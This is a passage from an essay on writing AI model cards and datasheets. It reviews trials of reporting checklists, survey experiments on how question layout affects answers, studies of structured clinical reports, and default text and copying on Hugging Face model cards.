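Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, tested a writing aid called COBWEB. They gave 41 master's and doctoral students four hours to write most of a methods section, in six parts, each student working from the protocol of a different real trial. For three parts, chosen at random, the screen showed the relevant CONSORT item, bullet points listing what to include, and an example of good reporting. For the other three, it showed an empty text box. Because each student wrote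 both with and without help, differences in ability did not distort the comparison.

Before the trial, the researchers listed the key facts in each protocol and gave each a weight. Two assessors then looked for those facts without knowing which parts a student had written with help. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

| Part of the methods section | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
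| Trial design | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Randomisation | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Participants | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Interventions | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Blinding | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Outcomes | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| All six parts | 7.1 | 5.0 |

The aid helped most with trial design, where students without it had left out most of what the assessors looked for. It made no clear difference to the parts on blinding (who knew which treatment a patient was getting) and outcomes. Barnes and colleagues point out that students already did fairly well on these two parts, although scores of about six out of ten left plenty of room for improvement. More than half of the students said they were familiar with reporting guidelines, so they too may have known of the advice without thinking of it as they wrote.

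Students who used the aid also outscored the corresponding parts of the articles that the original researchers had published in leading journals, by 7.1 to 5.4. Students without the aid did about as well as the articles. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the assessors knew which texts came from the journals.

COBWEB's assessors gave full credit when the protocol lacked a piece of information and the student said so. A scoring scheme for model cards could copy this rule.

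The conditions strongly favoured the aid. The students were given every available fact, whereas an engineer may have to ask five teams for the same information. They were writing about other people's trials, so a damaging detail could not hurt them. The aid and the scoring both drew on CONSORT, so the prompts covered much of what the assessors looked for. The assessors did not judge whether the fuller text was harder to read. The trial is good evidence that prompts help people transfer known, harmless facts into a document, but documentation requires more than that.

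### A checklist at submission

The IICARus trial, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), tested a requirement that came later, after authors had finished writing. The researchers worked with the journal *PLOS ONE*, which received 1,689 suitable manuscripts between March and June 2015. For a random half, the journal told authors that they had to complete a checklist before review, giving the page on which the manuscript dealt with each item. The checklist was based on ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting experiments on animals. The other half went through the usual process. The authors did not know they were in an experiment.

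The journal eventually accepted 672 of the papers. Trained reviewers scored these against 38 parts of the guidelines, without knowing which authors had received the request. No paper in either group met all of them. The typical paper met 37% of the relevant parts without the checklist and 40% with it.

Only one of the 38 parts improved by more than chance could readily explain. The share of papers describing the animals' living conditions, such as food, temperature and hours of light, rose from 52% to 74%. The share discussing the study's limitations went from 26% to 28%, and the share reporting whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had been treated stayed at about 19%. Laboratories usually know what they feed their mice and have no reason to hide it, so living conditions were probably the easiest gap to fill. If the measurements had not been made blind, it was too late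 to change that, and the researchers would have had to admit a weakness to the journal deciding whether to publish their paper.

The checklist may have improved reporting of whether the researchers had assigned animals at random. The share of papers that stated this was 29% without the checklist and 42% with it, but Hair and colleagues decided to look at this figure separately after planning the trial and did not test it statistically. The checklist also lengthened the typical accepted manuscript's time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

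Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could give a page number for information the manuscript did not contain. *PLOS ONE* also let papers proceed if the authors ignored two requests for the checklist, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in that group never had one. Hair and colleagues concluded that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no effect if nobody checks the answers.

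A small example from animal research shows how a completed checklist can mislead. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 studies from 2018, only three of which included a reporting checklist. The checklists did not always match the papers, and important information on the animals' welfare and health was missing or marked "not relevant". Three checklists are too few to show how common these problems are, but an editor who only counted completed forms would not have noticed them.

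### Conference checklists

AI researchers complete a similar checklist when they submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, reproduces the instructions. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "NA" and add a justification of one or two sentences. The conference rejects papers without the checklist before review. Reviewers can see the answers and use them in judging the paper, and the final checklist is published with the paper. Authors therefore have more reason to take this checklist seriously than those in the IICARus trial did.

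The 2024 checklist had 15 questions, including whether the paper discussed the limitations of the work. Others covered error bars, computing resources and possible harm to society. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that used GPT-4, a language model, to compare authors' checklist answers with their papers and suggest improvements. Authors submitted 234 papers voluntarily, and only they saw the feedback. They had answered "yes" to most questions, but the program recommended changes to at least eight of the 15 answers on every paper.

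In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper to the program a second time. They had rewritten at least one justification in 39 of those cases, and more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. In a survey, 35 responses described changes that authors planned to make. Of these, 14 mentioned improving justifications on the checklist, six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing, and no more than two mentioned the discussion of limitations.

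The feedback clearly produced more text in the form. It is harder to tell how much it improved the papers, since Goldberg and colleagues had no comparison group and the authors were volunteers. The researchers also found that an author could get better marks by using AI to rewrite the justifications, even with invented claims. Newer models would probably catch more of these inventions, but a program that reads only the paper and the checklist can't detect a failed test that appears in neither.

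This evidence doesn't show what the NeurIPS checklist itself achieves, because every author has to complete it and there is no comparison group. Some authors may read the questions months before the deadline and plan better experiments, in which case the checklist works as a prompt. Others may fill it in on the last night, which makes it closer to the form at *PLOS ONE*.

### Why timing might matter

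Barnes and colleagues argued that authors get guidelines too late, because changing a manuscript that is ready to submit is harder than writing the first draft with the guidelines at hand. Authors using COBWEB also had to write the requested information in a text box, while those completing the ARRIVE checklist had to say where it appeared, which a tired author can do by pointing to the nearest relevant passage.

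Two further trials make it harder to attribute better reporting to timing alone. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, researchers worked with more than 40 journals to give authors revising their papers a CONSORT checklist tailored to their trial. The checklist made no overall difference to how complete the papers were. That fits the case for earlier help, but the checklist also lacked COBWEB's instructions and may have had too many items.

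Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested early help in ordinary working conditions. They sent half of their volunteers a Word template that contained the guideline items, with links to explanations and examples. The rest received general advice and a recommendation to use the right guideline. Papers written with the template fully reported an average of 57% of items, compared with 50% for the others. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 percentage points in favour of the general advice to 18 in favour of the template. Of the 130 people who joined the trial, 93 dropped out or sent nothing the researchers could use, which left the trial too small to detect a modest benefit.

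COBWEB's students had a supervised four-hour session with nothing else to do. The volunteers who received templates had jobs, patients or courses, and nobody could require them to open the file. Engineers may likewise never see a prompt that is in a separate document. DocML's panel is beside the code, which at least avoids this problem.

Feedback from a reader may help more than a better form. Struthers and colleagues sent every author who finished a paper an expert's report on what was missing. In a later survey, all 18 respondents who had received the report before submitting to a journal said they had changed their papers. These changes were self-reported, and the most conscientious authors were probably the most likely to reply. Such reports also take a long time to produce. The two experts needed an average of at least an hour per paper just to settle their disagreements.

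None of these trials gave the same prompts to some writers at the first draft and to others at the end, so the advantage of early help is plausible but unproven. Another reason to expect an advantage in AI documentation is that early prompts leave time to fix problems. If the speech team notices the errors on Glaswegian accents early, it can still collect more recordings and retrain the model. If that works, the team can describe a problem it has largely fixed, which is less embarrassing than admitting to one it ignored. If the form arrives on the day of release, the team has no time to fix the problem before disclosing it.

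An engineer may also be franker in an early draft because few people will read it. Disclosure becomes risky again when the company prepares to publish, and a manager or lawyer can then remove what the engineer wrote in response to the prompt. If the company keeps the draft, an auditor could compare it with the published card and see what the team knew but left out.

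## How the layout of questions changes the answers

The speech-recognition team's model card could cover the same risks with an empty box headed "Risks", a list of common failures to tick, or a row for each failure with "yes" and "no" beside it. The team knows the same facts in each case, but a busy engineer can stop at a different point in each layout.

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling the relevant facts, forming a judgement and choosing an answer. Satisficing means cutting these steps short and giving the first answer that will do. People do it more when a question is difficult or they have little interest in getting it right. The answer may well be true, so satisficing isn't lying. For example, an engineer who has the error rate for each accent on file might write "Accuracy may vary with accent", which is true and saves opening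 the file.

Most research on layout comes from surveys. Respondents usually answer from memory, about themselves, in a few minutes, and their employers never see the answers. Engineers often have to look for the facts, and a customer or a court may later read what they wrote. Surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to how layout affects people who want to save effort, but they are poor evidence of whether layout makes people admit something that could hurt them. Doctors are a closer comparison because they fill in forms as part of their work.

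### Ticking what applies or answering every item

A "check all that apply" list is quick to complete because people mark only the items that apply to them. But an empty box may mean that the item doesn't apply, that the person couldn't decide, or that they never read it, and nobody can tell which. A forced-choice list instead requires a "yes" or "no" for every item.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, tested both layouts on Washington State University students in two web surveys and one paper survey. They assigned the layouts at random and made 16 comparisons, on subjects ranging from the sports teams students followed to how the university should choose applicants. On average, students ticked 4.1 items on a check-all list and said "yes" to 5.0 when they had to answer for each one. Forced choice drew more positive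 answers in all 16 comparisons, and only one of the differences could easily be due to chance.

Students also spent about two and a half times as long on the forced-choice questions as on the check-all lists. Marking "no" takes a little time, but Smyth and colleagues thought this could not explain the whole difference. They concluded that many students had satisficed on the check-all lists. Students who spent longer than average on a list ticked 5.6 items, compared with 3.7 for the rest. In eight of ten tests, the quicker students were also more likely to tick items when they were among the first three on the list than among the last three. If a model card listed risks alphabetically, engineers who answered quickly would be more likely to tick "accents", near the top, than "telephone audio", near the bottom.

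People might also say "yes" more often because agreeing is easier than disagreeing. Smyth and colleagues tested this on two questions by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" answer. If undecided students had been saying "yes" because it was easier, some should have moved to the new answer, but the number of "yes" answers did not fall.

A British replication was less reassuring. In *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015) gave adults from the general population two lists of eight items, one of ways to reduce poverty and one of things to like about a neighbourhood. Forced choice again drew far more positive answers. In the check-all group, 5% ticked "increasing trade union rights" as a way to reduce poverty, while 26% of the forced-choice group said "yes" to it. But people who took longer than average over the check-all list on poverty still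 ticked only 3.7 items on average, compared with 5.3 for the forced-choice group, so a lack of time and thought could not explain the whole gap.

Nicolaas and colleagues then interviewed 37 of the participants about how they had reached their answers. Nearly all the careless answers on the poverty questions were "yes", and people who were torn between "yes" and "no" also tended to choose "yes". "To tell you the truth, I just clicked it," one said. These interviews probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had picked about half of the interviewees for having earlier agreed with two opposite statements. The researchers still recommended forced choice, but advised caution where a question is difficult or where "yes" is the more respectable answer.

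In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) asked 4,581 US adults about 12 unwelcome events, such as bankruptcy, treatment for addiction, or being asked for a bribe. They chose these events because people were unlikely to say "yes" to them carelessly. Forced choice produced higher figures for all 12, by an average of eight percentage points. Lau and Kennedy reasoned that people sometimes hide such events but rarely invent them, so the higher figures were probably more accurate. They did not check the answers against records, so their conclusion depends on that reasoning.

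| Item | Source | Check all that apply | Yes or no for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to reduce poverty, average of eight | Nicolaas and colleagues | 36% | 61% |
| Things to like about the neighbourhood, average of eight | Nicolaas and colleagues | 49% | 72% |
| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairer | Lau and Kennedy | 36% | 52% |
| Denied coverage by a health insurer | Lau and Kennedy | 13% | 19% |
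| Bankruptcy, own or in the family | Lau and Kennedy | 27% | 37% |
| "Honor and duty are my core values" | Lau and Kennedy | 44% | 78% |

The last row comes from an earlier survey that asked people whether personal traits described them. Lau and Kennedy could not fully explain why the gap was so large, but noted that layout tends to affect answers to vague questions about attitudes more than answers to questions about events.

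US government researchers Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025) found a similar pattern in *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*. They randomly assigned 1,008 members of an online panel to select-all or forced-choice questions. Forced choice raised positive answers by 15.0 percentage points for opinions about surveys, 10.6 for steps taken to find work, 7.7 for appliances in the home and 3.2 for mobile apps used. It added about 25 seconds to a survey that took less than four minutes. That is very little compared with the hours an engineer may spend tracing a dataset, so a model card could use forced choice despite the extra clicks.

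The Kaplan survey also shows that readers can't tell from an empty check-all list alone whether someone meant "none of these" or skipped the question. About 15% of people left the check-all list of apps empty. With forced choice, 16% said "no" to every app and only 1% skipped the question, so most of the empty lists probably meant "none of these". For the question about finding work, about 5% left the check-all list empty. With forced choice, fewer than 1% said "no" to everything and about 5% skipped the question, so those empty lists probably came from people who had not answered.

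The case for forced choice on a model card is strongest when the engineer knows about a failure but wouldn't have thought to tick it, and weaker when the engineer would rather not mention it. In these surveys, careless or undecided people tended to answer "yes", which usually had no consequences for them. On a list of a model's faults, "yes" is an admission, so a careless engineer is more likely to mark "no" all the way down. A customer might then mistake eight hasty "no" answers for the results of eight tests. Lau and Kennedy replaced the bare "yes" and "no" with full answers such as "Yes, has happened to me", and a model card could offer "tested, no problem found" and "not tested".

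### When "yes" brings more questions

A filter question decides whether the respondent has to answer follow-up questions. Someone who says they have bought a coat this year, for example, might then have to give the price, the shop and the person it was for. If the next question is about shoes, they may falsely answer "no" because they have learned that it is quicker. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting.

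Researchers usually study the effect of question layout by comparing two arrangements. In the interleaved arrangement, each filter question comes immediately before its own follow-ups, so people soon learn that a "yes" leads to more questions. In the grouped arrangement, people answer all the filters before any follow-ups. If the grouped filters get more "yes" answers, people may have answered "no" untruthfully to some of the interleaved ones.

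Early experiments found this difference in questions about mental health, where people might say "no" from embarrassment as well as to save time. In *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison with mostly harmless topics, which made embarrassment a less likely explanation. The layout still generally changed the answers. The effect grew as people answered more filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as one would expect if people were trying to avoid work.

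Kreuter and colleagues also checked some of the answers against outside information. Grouping the filters drew more "yes" answers, but they found no evidence that it made the answers more accurate. Grouping also left more of the follow-up questions unanswered. If a model card used this arrangement, engineers might acknowledge more failures but describe fewer of them.

Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) later reached a different conclusion about accuracy by conducting a telephone survey and linking the answers to administrative records. The grouped filters gave more accurate results, and the records supported the idea that people say "no" to shorten the interview better than the idea that they say "yes" to be agreeable. But they also found that this underreporting does not always occur.

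This effect did not appear among people who answer surveys for money online. *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, by Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues, surveyed about 400 people from a crowdsourcing site and an online survey panel. The 30-minute survey had 267 items, including five sets of filters on subjects such as clothes, leisure and credit cards. For clothing, people said "no" to an average of 2.5 of the six filters when they were interleaved and 2.2 when they were grouped. For the other four subjects the averages differed by no more than 0.1, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect. Filters evidently do not always produce false answers, even in a survey long enough to give people a good reason to take shortcuts.

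The datasheet also has a filter question, "Does the dataset relate to people?" A writer who answers "no" can skip questions about matters such as consent, privacy and the dataset's effect on the people in it. In Boyd's experiment, the question about those effects made one participant start to feel uncomfortable with the project. The answer to the filter is clearly "yes" for voice recordings, but for satellite images of villages, or computer code that contains programmers' names, a tired writer could argue for "no" to save time.

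Grouping would probably help less in AI documentation than in surveys. Gebru and colleagues advised dataset creators to read every question before they start, so a conscientious writer knows from the start which answers lead to more work. An engineer who fills out the same form for every release also learns this. It might be better to make the answers take about the same effort. If "no" also required a sentence on how the team had checked, the engineer would save little effort by choosing it. None of these experiments tested that idea, and people might respond with a stock sentence.

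### Fields the writer cannot skip

Engineers may judge how much to write from the size of the answer box. A single line under "Risks" has room for only a phrase, which would look inadequate in a large box. A larger box may therefore draw longer answers, but an engineer can fill the extra space with general warnings as easily as with test results.

Making a field compulsory is a stronger measure. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues tested it in *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering* (2017) by sending students at two German universities 68 questions about relationships and sexuality. They required some students, chosen at random, to answer each question before continuing, and told the others that they could skip any question. The analysis covered 914 students.

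| | Could skip | Had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless answers to an open question | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Average length of answers to the open question | 74 characters | 54 characters |

Students who had to answer were also about 47% more likely to abandon the survey at any given point, although the true increase could be anywhere from 2% to more than 100%. Answers may have been shorter partly because students who would otherwise have skipped the question typed a few words to get past it. That would still be a poor result for readers, who would get an answer with little in it instead of an honest blank.

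The experiment is good evidence that compulsory questions can produce junk answers, but weak evidence that they produce dishonest ones. About a quarter of the students admitted to at least one dishonest answer, with almost no difference between the two groups. The researchers' summary lists "increased faking behavior" among the effects of compulsory answers, but they found only a small indirect link. Students who had to answer were slightly more annoyed, and annoyed students were slightly more likely to report faking.

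Other studies also found more dropout when answers were compulsory. The increase was substantial in *Forced-response in online surveys*, an experiment at the University of Vienna. Sischka, Décieux and colleagues (2022), a team that overlaps with the German one, reported more annoyance, more dropout and shorter open answers. An earlier article by members of the same team, *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (2015), points out that people typically have plausible reasons for not answering. For example, a team that built on another company's model has to make up a description of the training data or write something vague, unless the field also accepts "We don't know".

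When an employer requires a form before release, engineers who would otherwise have abandoned it may fill it with whatever the software accepts. Doctors are in a similar position when a prescribing system makes them record why a patient needs a drug before they can continue. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviews 21 studies of systems that encourage or require this. In one, the number of antimicrobial prescriptions without approval fell from 179 out of 200 to none after the field became compulsory, which is a perfect result if measured by completeness.

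Recorded reasons can be inaccurate. In a different hospital system, some doctors typed nonsense into the box, which prescribers described as a way around the approval process. Junior doctors recording a senior colleague's decision sometimes had to give a reason they did not know.

One of the studies compared reasons that doctors typed with reasons they picked from a list of uses approved in the hospital's guidelines for each drug. When doctors picked from the list, 94.5% of prescriptions appeared appropriate, compared with 74.6% when they typed the reason. But the odds that the stated reason was accurate were only a quarter as high when they picked from the list. Some doctors may have chosen the nearest approved reason or clicked on the wrong line. A menu of acceptable "intended uses" on a model card could similarly make answers tidier but less often true.

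Compulsory fields can also produce accurate answers. *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field* (Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues, 2023) checked 350 outpatient antibiotic prescriptions at a medical centre in Chicago, where doctors had to tick a common infection or choose "other" and type the reason. In 92.5% of cases, the answer matched the notes from the patient's visit. Half of the 16 inaccurate answers confused urinary infections with genital ones, so the centre reworded the options. Earlier studies of similar fields found accuracy between 74% and 97%.

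The Chicago doctors had an easy task because they had just seen the patient, they could choose the usual answers with one click, and most had no reason to hide the infection they were treating. A compulsory field for a model's licence or programming language should work equally well. The check also only compared two records of the same visit, so it would have missed a doctor who gave the same false reason twice.

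A field can require a more precise answer than the writer can give. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* describes a patient who told a doctor about knee surgery in 2003. The system required the exact type of operation, which neither of them knew, and had no option for plain "knee surgery". The doctor recorded it in a progress note instead, so a search of the proper field would not have found it.

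### Structured fields and free text in clinical reports

Medical researchers have compared free-text reports, in which the doctor decides what to mention, with structured reports, in which the doctor fills in specific fields by clicking through a list of organs and findings. Software often turns those choices into sentences.

*The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies* (Weimer, Künzel and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 128 doctors taking ultrasound courses in Germany, nearly all still in specialist training. Each doctor received images and case histories for two patients and wrote reports either in free text or with a structured template. Specialists compared their reports with model reports written by experts. They scored completeness by whether the doctor had mentioned each expected item, and accuracy by whether the doctor had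 described it correctly.

The structured reports were 72.4% complete and scored 77.3% for accuracy, compared with 20.5% and 12.5% for free text. These scores reflect more than how well doctors recognised disease. The researchers had told everyone to report any structure missing from the images as unremarkable, and the experts' reports listed these normal findings. A doctor who described a tumour well but left out the healthy thyroid would therefore lose points. Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that a report could score well without identifying every abnormality. The template group had also been trained to use the template.

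Across all the doctors' reports, completeness and accuracy had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. Most of that came from the difference between the structured and free-text groups. Among reports with the same layout, completeness was a poor guide to accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.30 for structured reports and 0.02 for free-text reports.

Experienced doctors benefited less. In *Structured panendoscopy reports improve report completeness and documentation time*, Bärhold, Wolpert and colleagues (2025) followed three senior surgeons in Tübingen through 64 panendoscopies, which are examinations of the throat, windpipe and gullet for tumours. After each operation, the surgeons dictated their usual free-text report and then completed a structured one. The researchers scored half of the reports and found that the structured ones were 81% complete, compared with 66% for the free-text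 ones.

The surgeons always completed the structured report second, so they had already rehearsed what to include, and some of them had helped develop the template. Both methods took the surgeons a little over four minutes per report, but a typist then needed almost six more minutes for each dictated report. The structured version saved labour overall and covered more, but the order of the reports makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the layout.

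Bärhold and colleagues also warn that if none of the options fits a finding, a surgeon may choose a close one, which could make the report imprecise or even misleading, so their template allowed free text at any point. An engineer choosing from a list of known failures could have the same trouble. If the speech model drops the word "not" from fast speech, the closest option might be "reduced accuracy", which hides the fact that the transcript can state the opposite of what the patient said.

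People who work through a list may also pay less attention to anything they did not expect. *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a small study of brain-tumour scans, gives some support for this. For 12 of 17 facts about the tumour, between 7% and 46% of free-text reports had no information, and the structured reports were more thorough. But the expert who completed the structured reports missed a second tumour on a nerve, a bulge in an artery and a small stroke, even though the form had entries for all three kinds of finding. The free-text reports also described a tumour's texture more clearly, such as which parts were solid and which were dead tissue.

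*Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* suggests the opposite. It compared reports on abdominal scans and found that structured reports were more likely to mention most organs, as well as findings unrelated to the reason for the scan, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The hospital's own radiologists wrote 77% of the structured reports and 54% of the free-text ones, so the two groups differed in who wrote them as well as in layout. Neither study can show whether a form makes radiologists less attentive. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly assigned the layout and included an unusual abnormality that no field covered.

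Structure also makes documents more alike. *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* used software to measure how much the wording of radiology reports varied before and after two departments introduced templates. Variation among reports on the same kind of scan fell by 27% overall, and by 88% for one type that radiologists completed by pointing and clicking. Brain-scan reports, which stayed in free text, changed little. Uniform wording helps a reader compare 20 patients or 20 models. But it also makes a careful "no abnormality" look identical to a careless one, whereas the details in free text sometimes show that the writer had looked.

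### One risks section in three layouts

Suppose the speech team knows about the errors on Glaswegian accents and the lack of tests on children, and one engineer has also noticed that the model sometimes invents a sentence during a long silence. The table shows the answers the research suggests three layouts would produce. The middle column assumes the engineer is busy but has nothing to fear from readers, and the last column assumes the company is also worried about losing customers.

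| Layout of the "risks" section | Busy engineer | Busy engineer at a worried company |
|---|---|---|
| "Tick all known risks": accents, background noise, children's voices, telephone audio | Ticks accents and noise | Ticks noise |
| "Are there any known risks?" A "yes" opens four questions about each risk: who it affects, how often, why, and what the team will do | "Yes", with accents described briefly, or "no" | "No" |
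| The same four risks, each marked "problem found", "tested, no problem found" or "not tested", with space for a figure, then a box for anything else the team has noticed | Accents: problem found, one word in three wrong. Children: not tested. The invented sentences may appear in the last box | Accents: problem found, with no figure, or a false "not tested". The last box is empty |

The tick list produces the shortest and most ambiguous answer. The team leaves "Children's voices" blank because it knows of no problem to report, but a school that wants to transcribe lessons might take the blank to mean there is no problem. With the filter, the engineer can skip four questions about each risk by answering "no" to one. That "no" could seem defensible to someone who thinks of accents as a limitation of all speech models.

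The item-by-item layout should work best with the engineer who has nothing to fear. "Not tested" is quick to write and gives the school the information it needs, and the engineer doesn't have to decide whether an untested use counts as a risk. But the layout depends on having the right items. None of the four covers invented sentences, so the reader learns about that failure only if the engineer reports it in the last box, and someone who has just completed a list may feel that the job is done.

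The inference from surveys is weakest in the last column. Nobody in those experiments risked losing a customer by answering truthfully, and no lawyer revised their answers. The Décieux survey covered an intimate subject, but the students' answers were unlikely to have consequences for them. A better test would give engineers a model with known flaws, assign the layouts at random, and tell half of the engineers that customers would read the card under the company's name. Comparing the two halves would show how much of each layout's advantage remains when honest answers could lose the company customers.

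Even so, the item-by-item layout requires a separate answer for each risk, so a worried company that wants to keep the accent problem quiet has to state that it found no problem or ran no test. An auditor with access to the test results could show that this statement was untrue, whereas nobody can prove that a box left empty on a tick list is false.

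## Default text and copying

A checklist still requires an engineer to tick items, but default text, the words that a tool puts into a document unless the writer changes them, requires no action. Copying a related model's card takes only a moment longer. Because both take so little effort, the cards on Hugging Face show which facts reach readers when nobody has to write them down.

### A card written by the training software

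Suppose the speech team builds its model by fine-tuning a public speech recogniser, which means training an existing model further on the team's own recordings. The team uses Transformers, a library of code from Hugging Face that includes a training program called the Trainer. The upload guide, Hugging Face's *Sharing*, describes a process with almost no writing in it:

1. Before training, the engineer switches on an option to upload the finished model.
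2. The Trainer trains the model and measures its performance on the evaluation data.
3. The engineer runs a one-line upload command.
4. The library generates a model card and publishes it with the model.

According to the guide, the command "automatically adds useful information like training hyperparameters and results" to the card. Hugging Face's source code for this step shows where each part comes from.

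| Part of the card | What the library inserts |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Its name, taken from the model's settings |
| Licence | The starting model's licence, if the developer gives none |
| Dataset | The name of a public dataset, or "an unknown dataset" |
| Results | Scores on the evaluation data |
| Model description | "More information needed" |
| Intended uses and limitations | "More information needed" |
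| Training and evaluation data | "More information needed" |
| Training procedure | Hyperparameters, results during training and software versions |

The library also adds a comment at the top of the file: "You should probably proofread and complete it, then remove this comment." Web pages don't display such comments, so a developer who never opens the file for editing won't see the advice. A text classifier uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2026 still had the comment, and the classifier's name still contained a placeholder instead of the owner's username.

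An engineer can also upload a model directly, without the Trainer, and the library then has fewer values to insert. One such card on Hugging Face has the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" 39 times, including under "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Its only complete sentence of advice, under "Recommendations", is that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", but the card doesn't name any. Hugging Face also hosts a very small model whose card contains only placeholders for its code, paper and documentation, and has no heading for limitations.

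These cards are poor, but some of the developers would otherwise have published no card. The stock sentence is more misleading than a placeholder because readers can mistake it for an answer instead of seeing that the developer left the section blank.

Some of the default sentences can be false. If the team loads its recordings from a spreadsheet file and doesn't name the dataset, the card will state that the model learned from "an unknown dataset", even though the team knows where the recordings came from. The code also ignores the starting model's name if it points to a folder on the developer's own computer. Unless the developer supplies another name, the card will state that the model "was trained from scratch". A hospital might wrongly conclude that the public recogniser's known faults are irrelevant to this model.

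### Emissions figures that nobody had to write

The best argument for default text comes from the environmental impact section, which developers almost never wrote themselves. Liang and colleagues found that 639 of the 32,111 model cards they studied covered environmental impact. In 542 of these, the text exactly matched the templates of AutoNLP (374 cards) or AutoTrain (168 cards), two tools that build a model from a developer's data and write part of its card.

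Without the tools' sections, 97 cards would be left, so the tools may have raised the share of cards with this information more than sixfold:

97 ÷ 32,111 = 0.3%

639 ÷ 32,111 = 2.0%

This calculation assumes that nobody would have written any of the 542 sections by hand, which is probably close to the truth. About three in a thousand of the other cards had such a section. At that rate, the developers who used the tools would have written roughly two sections by hand.

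In terms of the rule B > E + R, a developer had little to gain from reporting emissions and would have had to track the computer's energy use. Few readers would have complained about the figure, so effort was the only real obstacle, and the tools removed it. The tools also made reporting the default, so the figure would appear unless someone took it out.

The direct-upload card on Hugging Face shows how much depends on the measurement. It has an "Environmental Impact" heading too, with a link to an emissions calculator and placeholders for hardware type, hours used, cloud provider, region and carbon emitted. The developer would have had to find the first four and calculate the emissions, but hadn't done so.

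Liang and colleagues found that training and environmental impact were also the only sections developers filled in more often over time, and software can supply much of the content of both. The researchers traced only the emissions text to particular tools, so the study can't show that software caused the whole increase. But the pattern is what one would expect if developers were writing less and accepting more of what their tools inserted.

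### Risk sections left as they were

Default text did much less for the disclosure of risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a tool that drafts risk reports, examined 461,181 model cards from July 2024. A search for headings on subjects such as risk, bias, limitations and misuse found matching sections in 14% of the cards. Of those sections, 96% exactly duplicated text on another card, leaving 2,672 cards with distinct wording.

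Most of the duplicates that Rao and colleagues describe as copied content were placeholder text inserted by software, not warnings that developers pasted from each other. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by some of the same researchers, reports that 52,983 of the 64,116 cards with a risk section kept the default template, which includes a request for more information. Only 9,668 cards, or about 2% of all the cards, stated any risk.

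The catalogue also includes figures for October 2022, based on the models that Liang and colleagues studied.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 32,111 (43%) | 461,181 (60%) |
| Cards with a risk section | 5,546 (17%) | 64,116 (14%) |
| Cards that stated any risk | 4,179 (13%) | 9,668 (2%) |
| Cards with distinct wording about risk | 322 (1.0%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |

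The 2022 column is slightly unreliable because the paper gives the number of cards with a risk section as both 5,546 and 4,546. An error of a thousand cards would not change the pattern. More models had a card in 2024 than in 2022, and the share of cards with a risk heading fell only a little, but the share that stated a risk fell by about five-sixths.

The default put a risk heading on tens of thousands of cards whose developers wrote nothing under it. But default text didn't necessarily make developers less candid. The number of cards that stated a risk more than doubled, while the total number of cards grew 14-fold. Many of the new cards may belong to people who would otherwise have uploaded a model with no card. Other developers may have left the default text alone because the page looked finished, when they would once have written a paragraph.

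Developers also copied text from other cards. Of the 9,668 cards that stated a risk, only 2,672 had distinct wording, so about 7,000, or nearly three-quarters, repeated a warning found on another card. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers matched only exact text at this stage and would have missed a copy with one word changed. Some developers may have reused a warning across several versions of their own model, which would be reasonable.

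The wording was often boilerplate, such as a warning that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Some developers described failures with particular dialects or with flaws in compressed images, and other developers could not copy those descriptions as safely.

### When a copied warning is right

A fine-tuned model often inherits faults from the original model, so its developer has good reason to repeat the original warning. Liang and colleagues quote a developer who fine-tuned the language model BERT and warned in the model card that "it may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". This warning is short and would fit many models, but it gives readers a cause for the possible biases and a place to look for details.

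Copying becomes less reliable as the new model moves further from the old one. A compressed version of a speech recogniser will probably share most of the original's faults. The speech team, however, has trained its model on medical consultations, which may have made it better with background noise and worse with names of people and places. If the team copied a warning from the original card about invented sentences during long silences, readers would assume that the team had seen this fault in its own model. The team could be more candid, without extra testing, by writing, "The original model invents sentences during long silences. We have not checked whether ours does."

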